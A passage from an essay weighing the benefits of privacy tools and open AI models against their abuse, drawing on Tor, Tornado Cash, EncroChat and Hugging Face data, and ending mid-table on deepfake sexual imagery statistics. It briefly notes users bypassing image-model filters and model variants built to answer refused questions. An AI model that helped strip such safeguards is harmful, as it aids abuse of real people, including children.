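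The effect is probably real, because it disappeared when Strauch and Weidmann assigned the protests random dates in the same year, and they found no such rise after pro-government protests or natural disasters. It was larger in countries that censored social media, although they added that test after registering their research plan. But they found no clear effect of the number of protesters or of violence by the security forces, and bridge use didn't respond more strongly than relay use, although they had expected it to. They can't tell whether the extra traffic came from activists, frightened bystanders or the police.

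Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) records a brutal crackdown on protesters in Iran in January 2026, followed by extreme censorship after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February. The censorship included the longest nationwide internet shutdown in the history of Freedom House's reports. Many Iranians reach Tor through Snowflake, which disguises their traffic by passing it through volunteers' browsers and other proxies. In *Staying ahead of censors in 2025*, meskio and shelikhoo (2025) call it the most used tool of its kind in Iran.

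Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money to run a Snowflake server, reported that the number of Tor users in Iran fell almost to zero during the January shutdown. The number of people using its server tripled between 21 and 27 January. The second shutdown began on 28 February, and Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large amount of internet traffic, reported that traffic from Iran dropped to well under 1% of its earlier level. Snowflake Daily Operations' May update reported that the number of people using its server nearly doubled when the government partly restored access on 26 May. The number tapered off in June. Proton VPN, a commercial service that also hides browsing, told TechRadar (2026) that sign-ups from Iran had risen by 17,500%, though a percentage that large mainly shows how few people had been able to sign up before.

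Iranians therefore used Tor least when they were most cut off, so the very small number of users during those 87 days understates how many people needed it. The Tor Project's *User Support Report for March 2026* (2026) mentions a survey in Farsi with about 13,400 responses, in which 12% said they could get online by hiding their traffic in the lookups that computers use to find websites. But the survey ran on Telegram, so it missed everyone who couldn't get online at all.

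The apparent number of Snowflake users in the United States also fell and rose with the Iranian shutdowns, probably because a database wrongly placed Iranian addresses in America. Snowflake Daily Operations reports a weaker version of the same pattern for Britain in June. If older data had the same error, curves like Jardine's would count some protected users in repressive countries as users in free ones.

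In Russia, the government has tightened its controls more gradually. meskio and shelikhoo report that in June 2025 Russian censors began listing most of the Tor Project's newest type of bridge, and the project responded by handing out bridges through Telegram. *2026 March update* (Nordberg, 2026) describes new blocking of Snowflake, and *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports more blocking of VPNs and their removal from app stores. The government would probably not do this if nobody used such tools to escape its control. But usage doesn't show how much people benefit, since an Iranian who got back online in May might have found out that her brother was alive or might have watched a film.

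### Edits to Wikipedia

Researchers can judge what Tor users contribute when the work is public. Wikipedia tries to stop people from editing through Tor because it expects vandalism, but for years some edits got past its block. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) found 11,363 of these edits from between 2007 and 2018 and compared them with edits by three other groups from the same months. Four people judged more than 800 edits from each group without knowing who had made them. Tran and colleagues also calculated how often other editors undid each group's work and how much of it survived the next seven revisions.

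| Editors | Edits that the judges considered not damaging | Article edits that others undid | Average number of words and fragments of code that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 70.1% | 41.1% | 547 |
| Other people without accounts | 72.1% | 30.3% | 282 |
| Account holders making their first edit | 64.6% | 35.2% | 456 |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 92.7% | 5.5% | 836 |

NYU's press release *Tor users* calls the Tor edits "just as valuable" as those of other groups. That is roughly right for newcomers and people without accounts, but experienced editors did much better. Tor users also quarrelled more. When they undid someone else's edit, other editors let the change stand only 29% of the time, compared with 71% for other people without accounts. Openly stated prejudice against Tor explains little of this, since only 7.6% of the 2,124 reasons given for undoing a Tor user's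 work mentioned anything related to anonymity or the ban.

The Tor edits that got past Wikipedia's block might be better or worse than those it would get if it lifted the ban. People who kept trying until they got through may have been devoted contributors or banned users with a grudge. The loss of contributions is easier to see, because only 562 Tor edits got through from 2014 to early 2018, once the block worked properly. Tor users had been more likely than other groups to edit articles on politics, technology and religion, where some contributors have good reason to hide their names. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) found that many of the edits fitted Wikipedia's norms, but also that keeping contributors safe may put the site at risk.

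These results hint at how many of the people who use Tor to visit ordinary websites are abusers, which the traffic studies couldn't measure. About 30% of edits made through Tor were damaging, compared with 28% of edits by other people without accounts, and "damaging" included careless writing. The gap may be larger for more serious abuse. Tran and colleagues cite a claim by Sqreen, a security company, that a visitor from Tor was six to eight times more likely than others to attack a website.

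### Why people in danger need a crowd

A person can be anonymous only among other people. Suppose that an unsigned article accuses a mayor of corruption, and only one person in town uses Tor. Her internet provider can't see what she did with it, but it can see that she uses it, and that may be enough for the mayor to conclude that she wrote the article. If *n* people were using Tor at the time and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1/*n* chance of being the author.

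In *Infrastructural power*, the criminologist Ben Collier explains that Tor began with US Navy researchers who wanted to communicate secretly over networks that foreign governments controlled. If only the navy had used the system, anyone who saw a connection to it would have known it was the navy's, so the researchers opened it to the public to hide their messages among innocent traffic.

The crowd also has to be varied. If 50 people in a country use Tor and all of them are dissidents, the police can arrest everyone who connects. If another 4,950 use it to avoid advertisements and watch videos, only 1% of users are dissidents, and connecting is very weak evidence that someone is one. Routine users therefore help protect people in danger, even if their own reasons for using Tor are trivial. Jardine suggests that some people in liberal countries may use Tor purely to provide this cover.

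The protection each additional user adds shrinks quickly as the crowd grows. One more person reduces an observer's chance of correctly guessing who a user is from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* + 1), a difference of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With 10 users, that is almost one percentage point, but with 10,000 it is about one in a hundred million. The new user's location also matters. Another user in Germany doesn't help hide a user in Cuba from her internet provider, but does help hide her from the websites she visits. Abusers also add to the crowd, which hides them just as well as anyone else. But if their crimes damage Tor's reputation and scare ordinary people away, they make everyone else less safe.

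When someone runs an open AI model on her own computer, her questions are just as private whether or not anyone else uses it. The model would also keep working during a shutdown like Iran's if she had already downloaded it. Other users do give her a little cover when she downloads the model, since downloading a file that millions of others have downloaded attracts little suspicion. Routine users can also help by, for example, finding faults or making smaller versions that run on cheap laptops.

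AI developers mostly can't argue, as Tor's developers can, that shutting out routine users would expose the people in danger. A rural doctor who uses a model does almost nothing to hide a dissident who uses the same one. Her use counts in favour of the release only for its value to her and her patients.

### How the people who build and run Tor justify accepting abuse

Collier interviewed 26 members of the Tor community, mostly developers and volunteers who run relays, and read more than sixteen years of mailing lists and design documents. He found three ways of thinking about abuse, though many people combined them.

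Engineers tended to see crime as an unavoidable cost of taking power away from governments and companies that can watch everyone. They pointed out that the powerful decide what counts as a crime, and that campaigning for gay rights is illegal in some of the countries where people most need Tor. Many were happy for the police to pursue individual suspects but objected to building surveillance into the network. They hoped Tor would become as ordinary as the encryption that protects online shopping, which people also once associated with criminals.

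Most of the relay operators preferred to call Tor neutral. One compared it to a knife, which can cut an apple or kill a man. European law protects companies that merely carry data, and operators fear losing that protection if they start choosing what to carry. One wanted to block botnets from his relay but didn't think he was allowed to. Operators may sincerely believe that Tor is neutral, but they also have a legal reason to say so. Some set up small companies to own their relays, so that an investigation of child abuse images begins with a polite letter instead of a police raid.

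Activists, who became more influential after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, say that Tor exists for human rights, journalism and private browsing. They are more willing to admit that abuse is a problem, but argue that it makes up a very small percentage of use. They also think that Tor's reputation affects who uses it, and that advertising its good uses will therefore attract better users.

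The activists come closest to weighing protected users against abusers, because their argument depends on how much abuse there is. The claim of neutrality would be the same whether abusers were 1% of users or 90%. That claim also fits an AI developer less well than a relay operator, because the operator passes along data he can't read, while the developer chooses what the model learns and can test it before release. The engineers' argument supports open models more strongly, because a government that can inspect every question people put to a hosted model has the kind of power the engineers want to take away. But it shows only that some people need a model they can use without being watched, and a less capable one might be enough.

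Some activists were willing to condemn onion services while defending Tor Browser. One core contributor had spoken warmly of chaos and of letting society catch up with technology, but also told Collier that onion services might save the planet in some possible world, but maybe not in this one. AI developers make a similar distinction when they remove dangerous material from the training data before a release.

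## Transaction, police and court records of privacy tools

Researchers can measure abuse of a payment tool more directly than abuse of Tor, because most cryptocurrencies make every payment public. The records omit names, but anyone can see how much one address, a kind of numbered account, sent to another. This exposes ordinary people as well as criminals. An employee paid in cryptocurrency, for example, lets her employer see where she spends her wages. A mixer protects her, as it would a thief, by pooling each user's money with other people's so that nobody can tell which coins that user took out.

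### How analysts calculate an illicit share

Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer, dates from 2019 and runs mainly on Ethereum, a network whose currency is ether. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how it works. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a pool, together with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later she proves mathematically to the pool that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool pays the same sum to a new address of hers. The sums are fixed because an unusual deposit would be easy to match to a withdrawal of the same amount. The pools are smart contracts, programs that sit on the public payment record and run automatically.

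Everyone can see the deposits and the withdrawals, but not which deposit goes with which withdrawal. To estimate abuse, an analyst traces each deposit back to the addresses its coins came from, checks those addresses against lists of known thieves and swindlers, and divides the matching deposits by the total.

The estimated share of abuse depends heavily on whether the analyst counts users or money. Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2022), in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, found that 39,821 addresses had deposited 3.54 million ether by October 2022. Of the 6,611 addresses on their list of those linked to attacks and scams, 172 had deposited 194,448 ether, either directly or through one other address. These made up about 0.4% of the depositing addresses but 5.5% of the money, because they deposited about 13 times the overall average. The share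 of people may differ from 0.4%, since one person can use many addresses.

Abusers' measured share also depends on whom the analyst labels an abuser. Wang and colleagues separately counted 2,376 addresses of traders who profit from the order in which the network processes payments. Most carry out "sandwich attacks", in which a program spots someone's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, then sells immediately afterwards. The victim pays more than she should have, but this isn't obviously a crime. Counting these traders as abusers raises abusers' share of addresses from 0.4% to 6.4%, but their share of the money only from 5.5% to 8.8%.

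Companies that trace cryptocurrency have longer lists and report higher figures. Elliptic estimated that $1.54 billion of the more than $7 billion that passed through Tornado Cash, or about 22%, was illicit, according to OODA Loop. Chainalysis counted $7.6 billion in total. Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity* reports that less than 11% of this came from thefts from other cryptocurrency services and about 18% from people and organisations under sanctions, though nearly all of that 18% arrived before the sanctions were imposed. Money sent before sanctions can still come from crime. Half of the sanctioned money entering mixers in 2022 came from Hydra, a Russian market that was selling drugs before it was sanctioned, according to Blockworks' *Illicit Crypto Moving to Mixers on Pace to Double in 2022* (2022).

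Officials gave the highest figures. When the U.S. Treasury (2022) imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, it said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, almost everything that ever went into it. The three thefts it listed come to about $559 million, or 7% of Chainalysis's total. An FBI tracing expert later testified that about half of the mixer's volume from 2020 to 2022 came from 16 hacks and scams, according to the law firm Venable (2025). That is hard to reconcile with a Dutch court's finding that $1.2 billion, about 16% of Chainalysis's total, came from 36 thefts. The court called 36 a lower limit and put the sum at $2.2 billion (29%) under a looser selection rule, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). Between a tenth and a third of the money was probably criminal, and it probably came from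 a much smaller fraction of the users.

### How the sanctions changed the share

The illicit share of mixer funds also changes quickly. Chainalysis found that the share for all mixers rose from 12% in 2021 to 23% in the first part of 2022. CoinGeek reports that Chainalysis later put Tornado Cash's share at 34% and said most of the illicit money came in "brief spikes". A thief with a hundred million dollars to hide can dominate a week's deposits, so a study that includes that week will find a very different share from one that ends just before it.

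The sanctions of August 2022 made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. The contracts kept working, but Cristodaro and colleagues found that transactions fell by more than 90% within a month on all three of the networks they studied. Popular wallet programs blocked the mixer or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions to the network refused to handle its payments. Because the mixer hides users among one another, each person who left also reduced the privacy of the rest and gave them a reason to leave too. Use did not recover after the government lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

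The long-run fall was smaller than 90%, though, with average weekly deposits on Ethereum down by about two-thirds. Comparing the deposit totals of Cristodaro and colleagues with those of Wang and colleagues shows about 48,000 deposits between October 2022 and June 2025, down from about 153,000 in the slightly longer period before.

Most of the people who left Tornado Cash were probably not criminals. *About $552.8M from Top 5 Hacks Laundered via Tornado Cash in 2024* (Syrotin, 2024), a count by the tracing company Global Ledger, found that the mixer received 457,768 ether in the first eleven months of 2024, over 60% of it from high-risk sources. That is about 300,000 suspect ether and 200,000 other ether a year. Before October 2022, the mixer took in almost 1.3 million ether a year. If Elliptic's 22% is right for that period, about 280,000 of it was illicit and about a million was not. By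 this estimate, the suspect inflow hardly changed, while the rest fell by four-fifths.

This calculation is rough, because "high-risk" may be a wider category than "illicit", and Elliptic measured dollars instead of ether. Cristodaro and colleagues also could not see whether people moved to other tools. But the calculation suggests that the abuser share can be a misleading way to judge a tool. A measure that scares away protected users but not abusers will make the tool look much worse, even though no more people are being robbed.

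Some of the lawful money came from people who didn't need privacy. Tornado Cash paid users in its own tokens for leaving money in the pools, and the addresses that collected these rewards had deposited 532,300 ether, 15% of the total. Wang and colleagues found that the scheme attracted people who took little care to hide. By contrast, Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who received asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, told a panel in 2026 that privacy tools let activists function as financial rules tighten, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for the developers. The public record can't show how many depositors needed privacy as she did, because it labels only the criminals.

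### Court rulings on code that no one controls

Tornado Cash is a close legal parallel to an open-weight model. Its developers gave up the power to change the contracts, so they could neither withdraw them nor turn anyone away. According to the law firm BCLP, this decided the challenge to the sanctions. American law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, but on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that code isn't property if nobody can control it or keep others from using it. The court concluded that the Treasury had "overstepped its congressionally defined authority" (quoted in *zkMixer*, 2025). BCLP notes that the reasoning probably wouldn't protect services whose operators keep some control.

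The ruling was about sanctions and didn't protect the developers from prosecution. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024. He argued that users were responsible for the abuse and that he had no technical way to prevent it. The judges replied that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he "should have built it in". They also found that he had discussed the thefts in chat groups and kept making the mixer more anonymous.

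Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. The appeal still had no hearing date in mid-2026, and the panel's moderator hoped for one in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, says that a developer shouldn't have to answer forever for what others do with code he can't change. BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* reports a narrower objection from Dutch lawyers, who say the judgment doesn't properly settle what Pertsev knew about the origin of the money, or whether he knew it when he did the things he was convicted of.

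In New York, prosecutors charged another developer, Roman Storm, and told the jury that privacy was a "cover story" for a business that served criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Storm knew of more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and that he and his co-founders made over $12 million. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. A year later the judge postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, and Storm's request to be acquitted of the licensing charge was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Neither man's case is likely to end before 2027.

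Crypto Valley Journal (2026) also reports that American politicians from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect people who write code from criminal prosecution. The DeFi Education Fund had warned the court that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people later misuse.

That warning seems exaggerated, since prosecutors relied on evidence that Storm knew about particular crimes and made money from the service. The law is also much more settled for mixer operators who move each customer's money themselves and can refuse to do so. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog.

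These cases don't settle AI developers' legal position, but they show which facts courts might care about. The Dutch reasoning threatens open releases more, because a developer that releases a model it could have hosted has also chosen to give up control. But the judges thought Tornado Cash was built in a way that suited criminals, and that it carried out the central act of the crime, hiding the money, by itself. That description might fit an image model altered to undress people in photographs, but it fits a general language model poorly, because most of what such a model does has nothing to do with crime.

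### EncroChat and mass-market messaging

EncroChat sold modified phones that sent encrypted messages. A phone cost about €1,000, and six months of service another €1,500. In the spring of 2020, French police, working with Dutch colleagues, used the company's servers to put spying software on the phones and copied messages for more than two months. Britain's National Crime Agency announced that EncroChat had 60,000 users worldwide, including 10,000 in Britain, and that it was used only to plan crimes such as drug dealing, money laundering and murder.

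That amounts to an abuser share of 100%, claimed by an agency that had just put great effort into breaking into the service. French investigators were more cautious. They found signs of crime on nearly two-thirds of the roughly 380 phones in France and described the others as inactive or not yet examined, so the true share there could have been anywhere from two-thirds to 100%. By June 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide, equal to about 11% of the number of users, though an arrest is not a conviction and some of those arrested may never have owned an EncroChat phone.

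Courts have mostly examined whether prosecutors could use the messages. England's Court of Appeal allowed them in 2021 because the police had taken them from the phones' storage rather than intercepting them in transit. A Berlin court refused to admit them that year, reasoning that owning a secure phone isn't enough to make someone a suspect. A higher court reversed this within two months, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with the prosecutors in 2022. The European Union's Court of Justice added in 2024 that judges must disregard such evidence if it is likely to be decisive and the defendant has no effective way to challenge it. None of these courts had to decide what share of the customers were criminals, and customers who used their phones for legal purposes, such as hiding an affair, would never have appeared before them.

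Still, an expensive phone sold quietly to people who want to hide will attract very different users from a free app. WhatsApp, which also encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, has more than two billion users. It has said that it bans over 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child sexual abuse material, which it detects from users' reports and from unencrypted information such as profile pictures. Each month's bans for this one kind of crime equal about 0.015% of WhatsApp's users, or five times the number of people who ever had EncroChat.

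Some of those accounts probably belong to people who had been banned before, and some of the suspicions will be wrong. But the comparison shows why a release decision needs both the share of users who are abusers and the number of abusers. The share indicates how many innocent people would lose a tool for each abuser who lost it, which was very few for EncroChat and would be thousands for WhatsApp. The number is a better guide to how many victims there might be. An abuse rate of only one user in ten thousand is a good reason not to treat users as suspects, but at that rate a tool with a billion users has 100,000 abusers.

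### How police find people who use Tor

A privacy tool's marginal risk depends partly on how many of its abusers the police would have caught without it. Suppose people use a tool to commit 1,000 crimes and the police solve 200. If the police would have solved 300 without the tool, it accounts for 100 of the 800 unsolved crimes. It also accounts for any crimes that people would have been too frightened to commit without it, which are much harder to count.

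In *Onion Services in the Wild*, Tippe and Tippe studied how American investigators identified people in 136 court cases filed between 2011 and 2023 that involved Tor's onion services. The defendants included 63 drug sellers, 33 people in child abuse cases and 16 people who ran onion services. Tippe and Tippe searched the court documents for the lead that first connected each defendant to the crime, although some documents didn't include it.

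Physical surveillance provided that lead in 20% of cases, more than any other method. Accomplices provided it in 10%. Drug sellers have to post their drugs, so police can watch post offices, check packages for fingerprints and order drugs themselves. Many defendants had also made simple mistakes, such as using the same nickname on Tor and on an ordinary website. Six of the 16 people who ran onion services were found because they had set up their servers badly.

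Only three cases involved an attack on Tor itself, and it was the same 2014 attack in all three. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had added relays to the network that revealed users' IP addresses, and the FBI obtained their records. The operation that followed took down more than 400 onion addresses. So in almost every case, Tor's encryption worked as intended and the police bypassed it.

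Anonymity was harder to get around when the crime left no parcel or accomplice to trace. To identify visitors to Playpen, a child abuse site, the FBI took over the site's server and used it to infect their computers with software that reported their real IP addresses. Police malware produced the lead in 14% of all the cases. It can identify many people at once, but it can also infect the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. In 2013, investigators took control of a company that hosted onion services and targeted users of an email service hosted there as well as users of the abuse sites.

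These cases can't show how often Tor users get away with crimes. Tippe and Tippe found them through Justice Department press releases, which rarely report failures, and the sample contains no acquittals. The cases show that hiding a user doesn't end an investigation, but they can't provide the figure of 200 in the example above, let alone the 300.

The same reasoning applies to mixers, since a thief eventually wants to spend the money. Wang and colleagues found that careless habits, such as using one address for both deposits and withdrawals, let them shrink the group of people a Tornado Cash user could be confused with by 27% on average. Whether misuse of an open AI model leaves traces depends largely on the crime. A scammer who writes messages with a model on his own computer still has to contact his victims and collect their money, and both steps leave traces. Someone who makes abusive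 pictures and never shares them may leave no traces outside his own computer.

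## Usage records and documented abuse of open AI models

Lawful use of an open model on a private computer usually leaves no outside trace, so researchers know less about the users of open models than about the users of Tor. They have records from companies that run open models for customers, download counts, and what some users have written about themselves. None of these sources shows what share of users are abusers. There is still a good deal of evidence about one kind of abuse, sexual images of real people.

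### Requests to hosted open models

Many companies host open models and charge for each request, so people can use these models without running them themselves. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that people who build products on open models often use them this way. The hosting companies can see what any other host sees, including who pays and how much each customer uses the model.

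One of the largest published datasets comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this traffic in *State of AI* (2025). By late 2025, open models handled about a third of the tokens.

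About 52% of the open models' tokens were for roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a conversation or story, and 15% to 20% were for programming. The roleplay category also included text that an automatic classifier had labelled as adult material. We can infer almost nothing about abuse from the 52% figure, because a game about dragons, a love story and a sexual scene about a real classmate could all count as roleplay, while a scam letter might count as business writing.

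The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of requests, and only from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Anyone with something to keep private, innocent or not, had a reason to refuse. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model for each purpose, because someone who talks to a fictional character all evening uses far more tokens than someone who wants one letter translated. The mix of uses also depends on the model. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up about 33% of tokens, and programming and technology together made up 39%.

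### Downloads

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Elsewhere in the report, they put the total at more than three billion. They removed suspicious spikes from some of the older data, which may explain part of the gap.

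One download can serve one person or thousands, and software that automatically fetches a small model each time it runs a test inflates the download count.

Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, almost half of the smaller total and far more than DeepSeek's models. On OpenRouter, however, DeepSeek's models accounted for 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen. The available usage data all show a general shift from American to Chinese models, which partly supports Lambert and Brand's argument that they show the same trends. But the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek suggests that downloads and hosted requests come largely from different users.

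The likely reason is model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which run on ordinary computers, made up about three-quarters of downloads. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that people often run small models themselves, where a service like OpenRouter can't record their use.

Making an altered version of a model takes more commitment than downloading it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face. But that total doesn't distinguish a variant made for Basque schoolchildren from one made to answer any question the original would refuse. Lambert and Brand's download figures also exclude image generators, the models behind the best-documented abuse.

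### Business use

In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They concluded that the models were already widely used across the economy but that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and its customers may never learn where the model came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

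The chairs did get figures from some companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, the models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so none of this use would have appeared in sales figures.

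According to the report summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The benefits are real but small for each person. An Airbnb guest, for example, might get a quicker answer about a broken boiler. Airbnb could presumably have bought a similar service from the developer of a closed model, in which case the marginal benefit is mostly the money it saved and the control it kept.

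The chairs chose the companies as examples to support their warning against dependence on China. Their report is good evidence that large businesses use open models for routine work, but it can't show what fraction of businesses do.

### Why nobody can calculate an overall abuser share

Suppose that hosts pooled their records and agreed on what counts as abuse. Let *h* be the fraction of all requests to open models that go through hosts, *a* the abuser share of those requests, and *b* the abuser share of requests that people make on their own machines. The abuser share of all requests is then

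*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

If half of all requests go through hosts and 1% of those are abusive, the overall abusive share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%, because the records put no limit on *b*, the abusive share of requests that don't go through hosts. The share that does go through hosts, *h*, is also unknown. The Tor studies had a similar gap for people who visited ordinary websites, but researchers could estimate the total number of users.

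*b* may differ from *a*. Criminals have a reason to avoid hosts, but so does a therapist with patients' notes. Private use therefore probably includes much of the worst abuse and many of the people who most need an open model. The available records mostly describe people in neither group.

### Which needs are documented

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to the interviews with Tor users. The researchers collected 52,518 posts, dated March 2023 to January 2025, and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They used software to sort the posts by topic, and one researcher then analysed about 130 of the most discussed.

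This method can show why people use open models, but not how many people have each reason. The members are also mostly enthusiasts who write in English, so the method can miss users such as a clinic that runs a model internally and has little reason to post about it.

Confidentiality is among the best documented of the needs usually cited in favour of open models. One forum member used a model in therapy and had to run it locally to protect patients' privacy. Others didn't want to send their code or personal data to a company. The House report adds a commercial example. The chairs accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. These cases show that the need exists, but nobody has measured how common it is.

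The need to avoid relying on a foreign provider is only partly documented. Forum members complained that companies had changed hosted models without warning and broken their work, but a provider in any country could do that. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, a company that had downloaded a model could keep using it, while a customer of a hosted service in China might suddenly lose access. This is a prediction, not a record of people who lost access to a foreign service and turned to an open model.

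Users can also become dependent on an open model. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. The company can keep using its current version indefinitely, but it depends on the developer for a better one.

The benefit of open models to speakers of poorly served languages has mostly been asserted rather than shown. The forum offers some evidence against it, since members gave weak handling of other languages and cultures as a reason not to use open models and thought closed models did better. But that evidence ends in January 2025 and comes from an English-speaking forum, so it is a poor guide to current models. People can also fine-tune an open model for a neglected language without asking the developer, which is a good reason to think open models could help these speakers but doesn't show how many have benefited.

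Safety researchers are easier to find because they publish. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers used open models to examine training data, make fine-tuning safer, and discover how easily safeguards fail. Much of this requires the weights, since a researcher can't test whether a safeguard survives retraining without retraining the model. Although the research is well documented, its effect on safety is not. It is also unclear how much of it researchers could have done if developers had given the weights only to them.

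Estimates of the wider economic benefit are weaker still. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank paper, acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open models. It infers a benefit from research on other subjects, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies. Open models differ from open-source software, which has had decades to spread and doesn't make it easy for a schoolboy to humiliate a classmate.

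Some reasons for using open models are harder to classify. Forum members wanted models without the usual restrictions to write horror stories and take part in erotic roleplay, which some defended as safer than ordinary pornography. If nobody else is involved, they are legitimate users with a routine need. The members also saw little risk in letting people alter models freely, because bad actors will exist with or without open models. That is true, but open models may let bad actors do more harm, as the record of sexual images suggests.

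### Sexual images of real people and children

Before AI image generators, making a convincing fake sexual image took skill and time. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues trace the change to 2022 in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). That April, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which could produce realistic pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI kept the model closed, removed sexual material from its training data, and blocked many requests. Users got around some of these protections, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

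In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data included pornography and some child abuse images. Its protections were a filter that users could switch off and terms of use that nobody could enforce. Within months, people had formed communities to make sexual images of others without their consent. The two models are useful to compare because they appeared close together, but the comparison can't show how much of the abuse came from releasing the weights, since the models differed in their training data as well as their openness.

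The number of images has grown quickly. The American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these totals include other offences, such as AI-written advice on grooming. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 services offering to make sexual images of people without their consent had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Some people may have visited several sites, and some may not have made any images.

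The latest figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them taken down. It identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Newspapers reported a 40% rise, but that figure compares six months with twelve.

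The total counts only images that analysts found and checked, so it depends partly on how hard they looked and leaves out images that people made and kept to themselves. It also covers only still pictures. In January 2026, the IWF reported finding about 265 times as many realistic AI videos in 2025 as in 2024. There were very few such videos in 2024, but the IWF said the newer ones often showed real, recognisable children.

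Most of the victims are female. Girls appeared in 98% of the IWF's 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Most of the images showed children between 7 and 13, and some showed children under two. In a 2023 study of sexual deepfakes that Kamachee and colleagues cite, South Korean singers and actresses made up 53% of the people the researchers identified. Early users of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. Better tools then put anyone with a few photographs online at risk, and many users of these tools are minors.

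Children also report images of themselves to a British service that helps get them removed. By early October 2026, the service had received 420 reports that year of pictures the children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article. These figures are among the few direct counts of third-party victims, and they surely undercount the victims, because a child has to know about both the picture and the service to make a report.

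Some of this abuse involves closed models, and it is often impossible to tell from a picture which model made it. Around the beginning of 2026, many people used Grok, a closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. At the peak, it produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. That is more than the IWF identified in half a year, although the IWF counts only illegal images of children that its analysts have checked. Because Grok is closed, xAI could restrict it afterwards, and did so to some extent. But the episode shows that keeping a model closed protects people only if the company wants to protect them.

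### How developers and hosts changed the pattern

Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Users complained that the model was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. The next major version, SDXL, came out in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI trained it on sexual material again, though the company didn't say so.

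The researchers counted the variants of each model generation on Civitai, a site where people share altered image and video models. They published the number of sexual variants and its ratio to the number of other variants. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Sexual variants | Other variants (approximate) | Sexual share of all variants |
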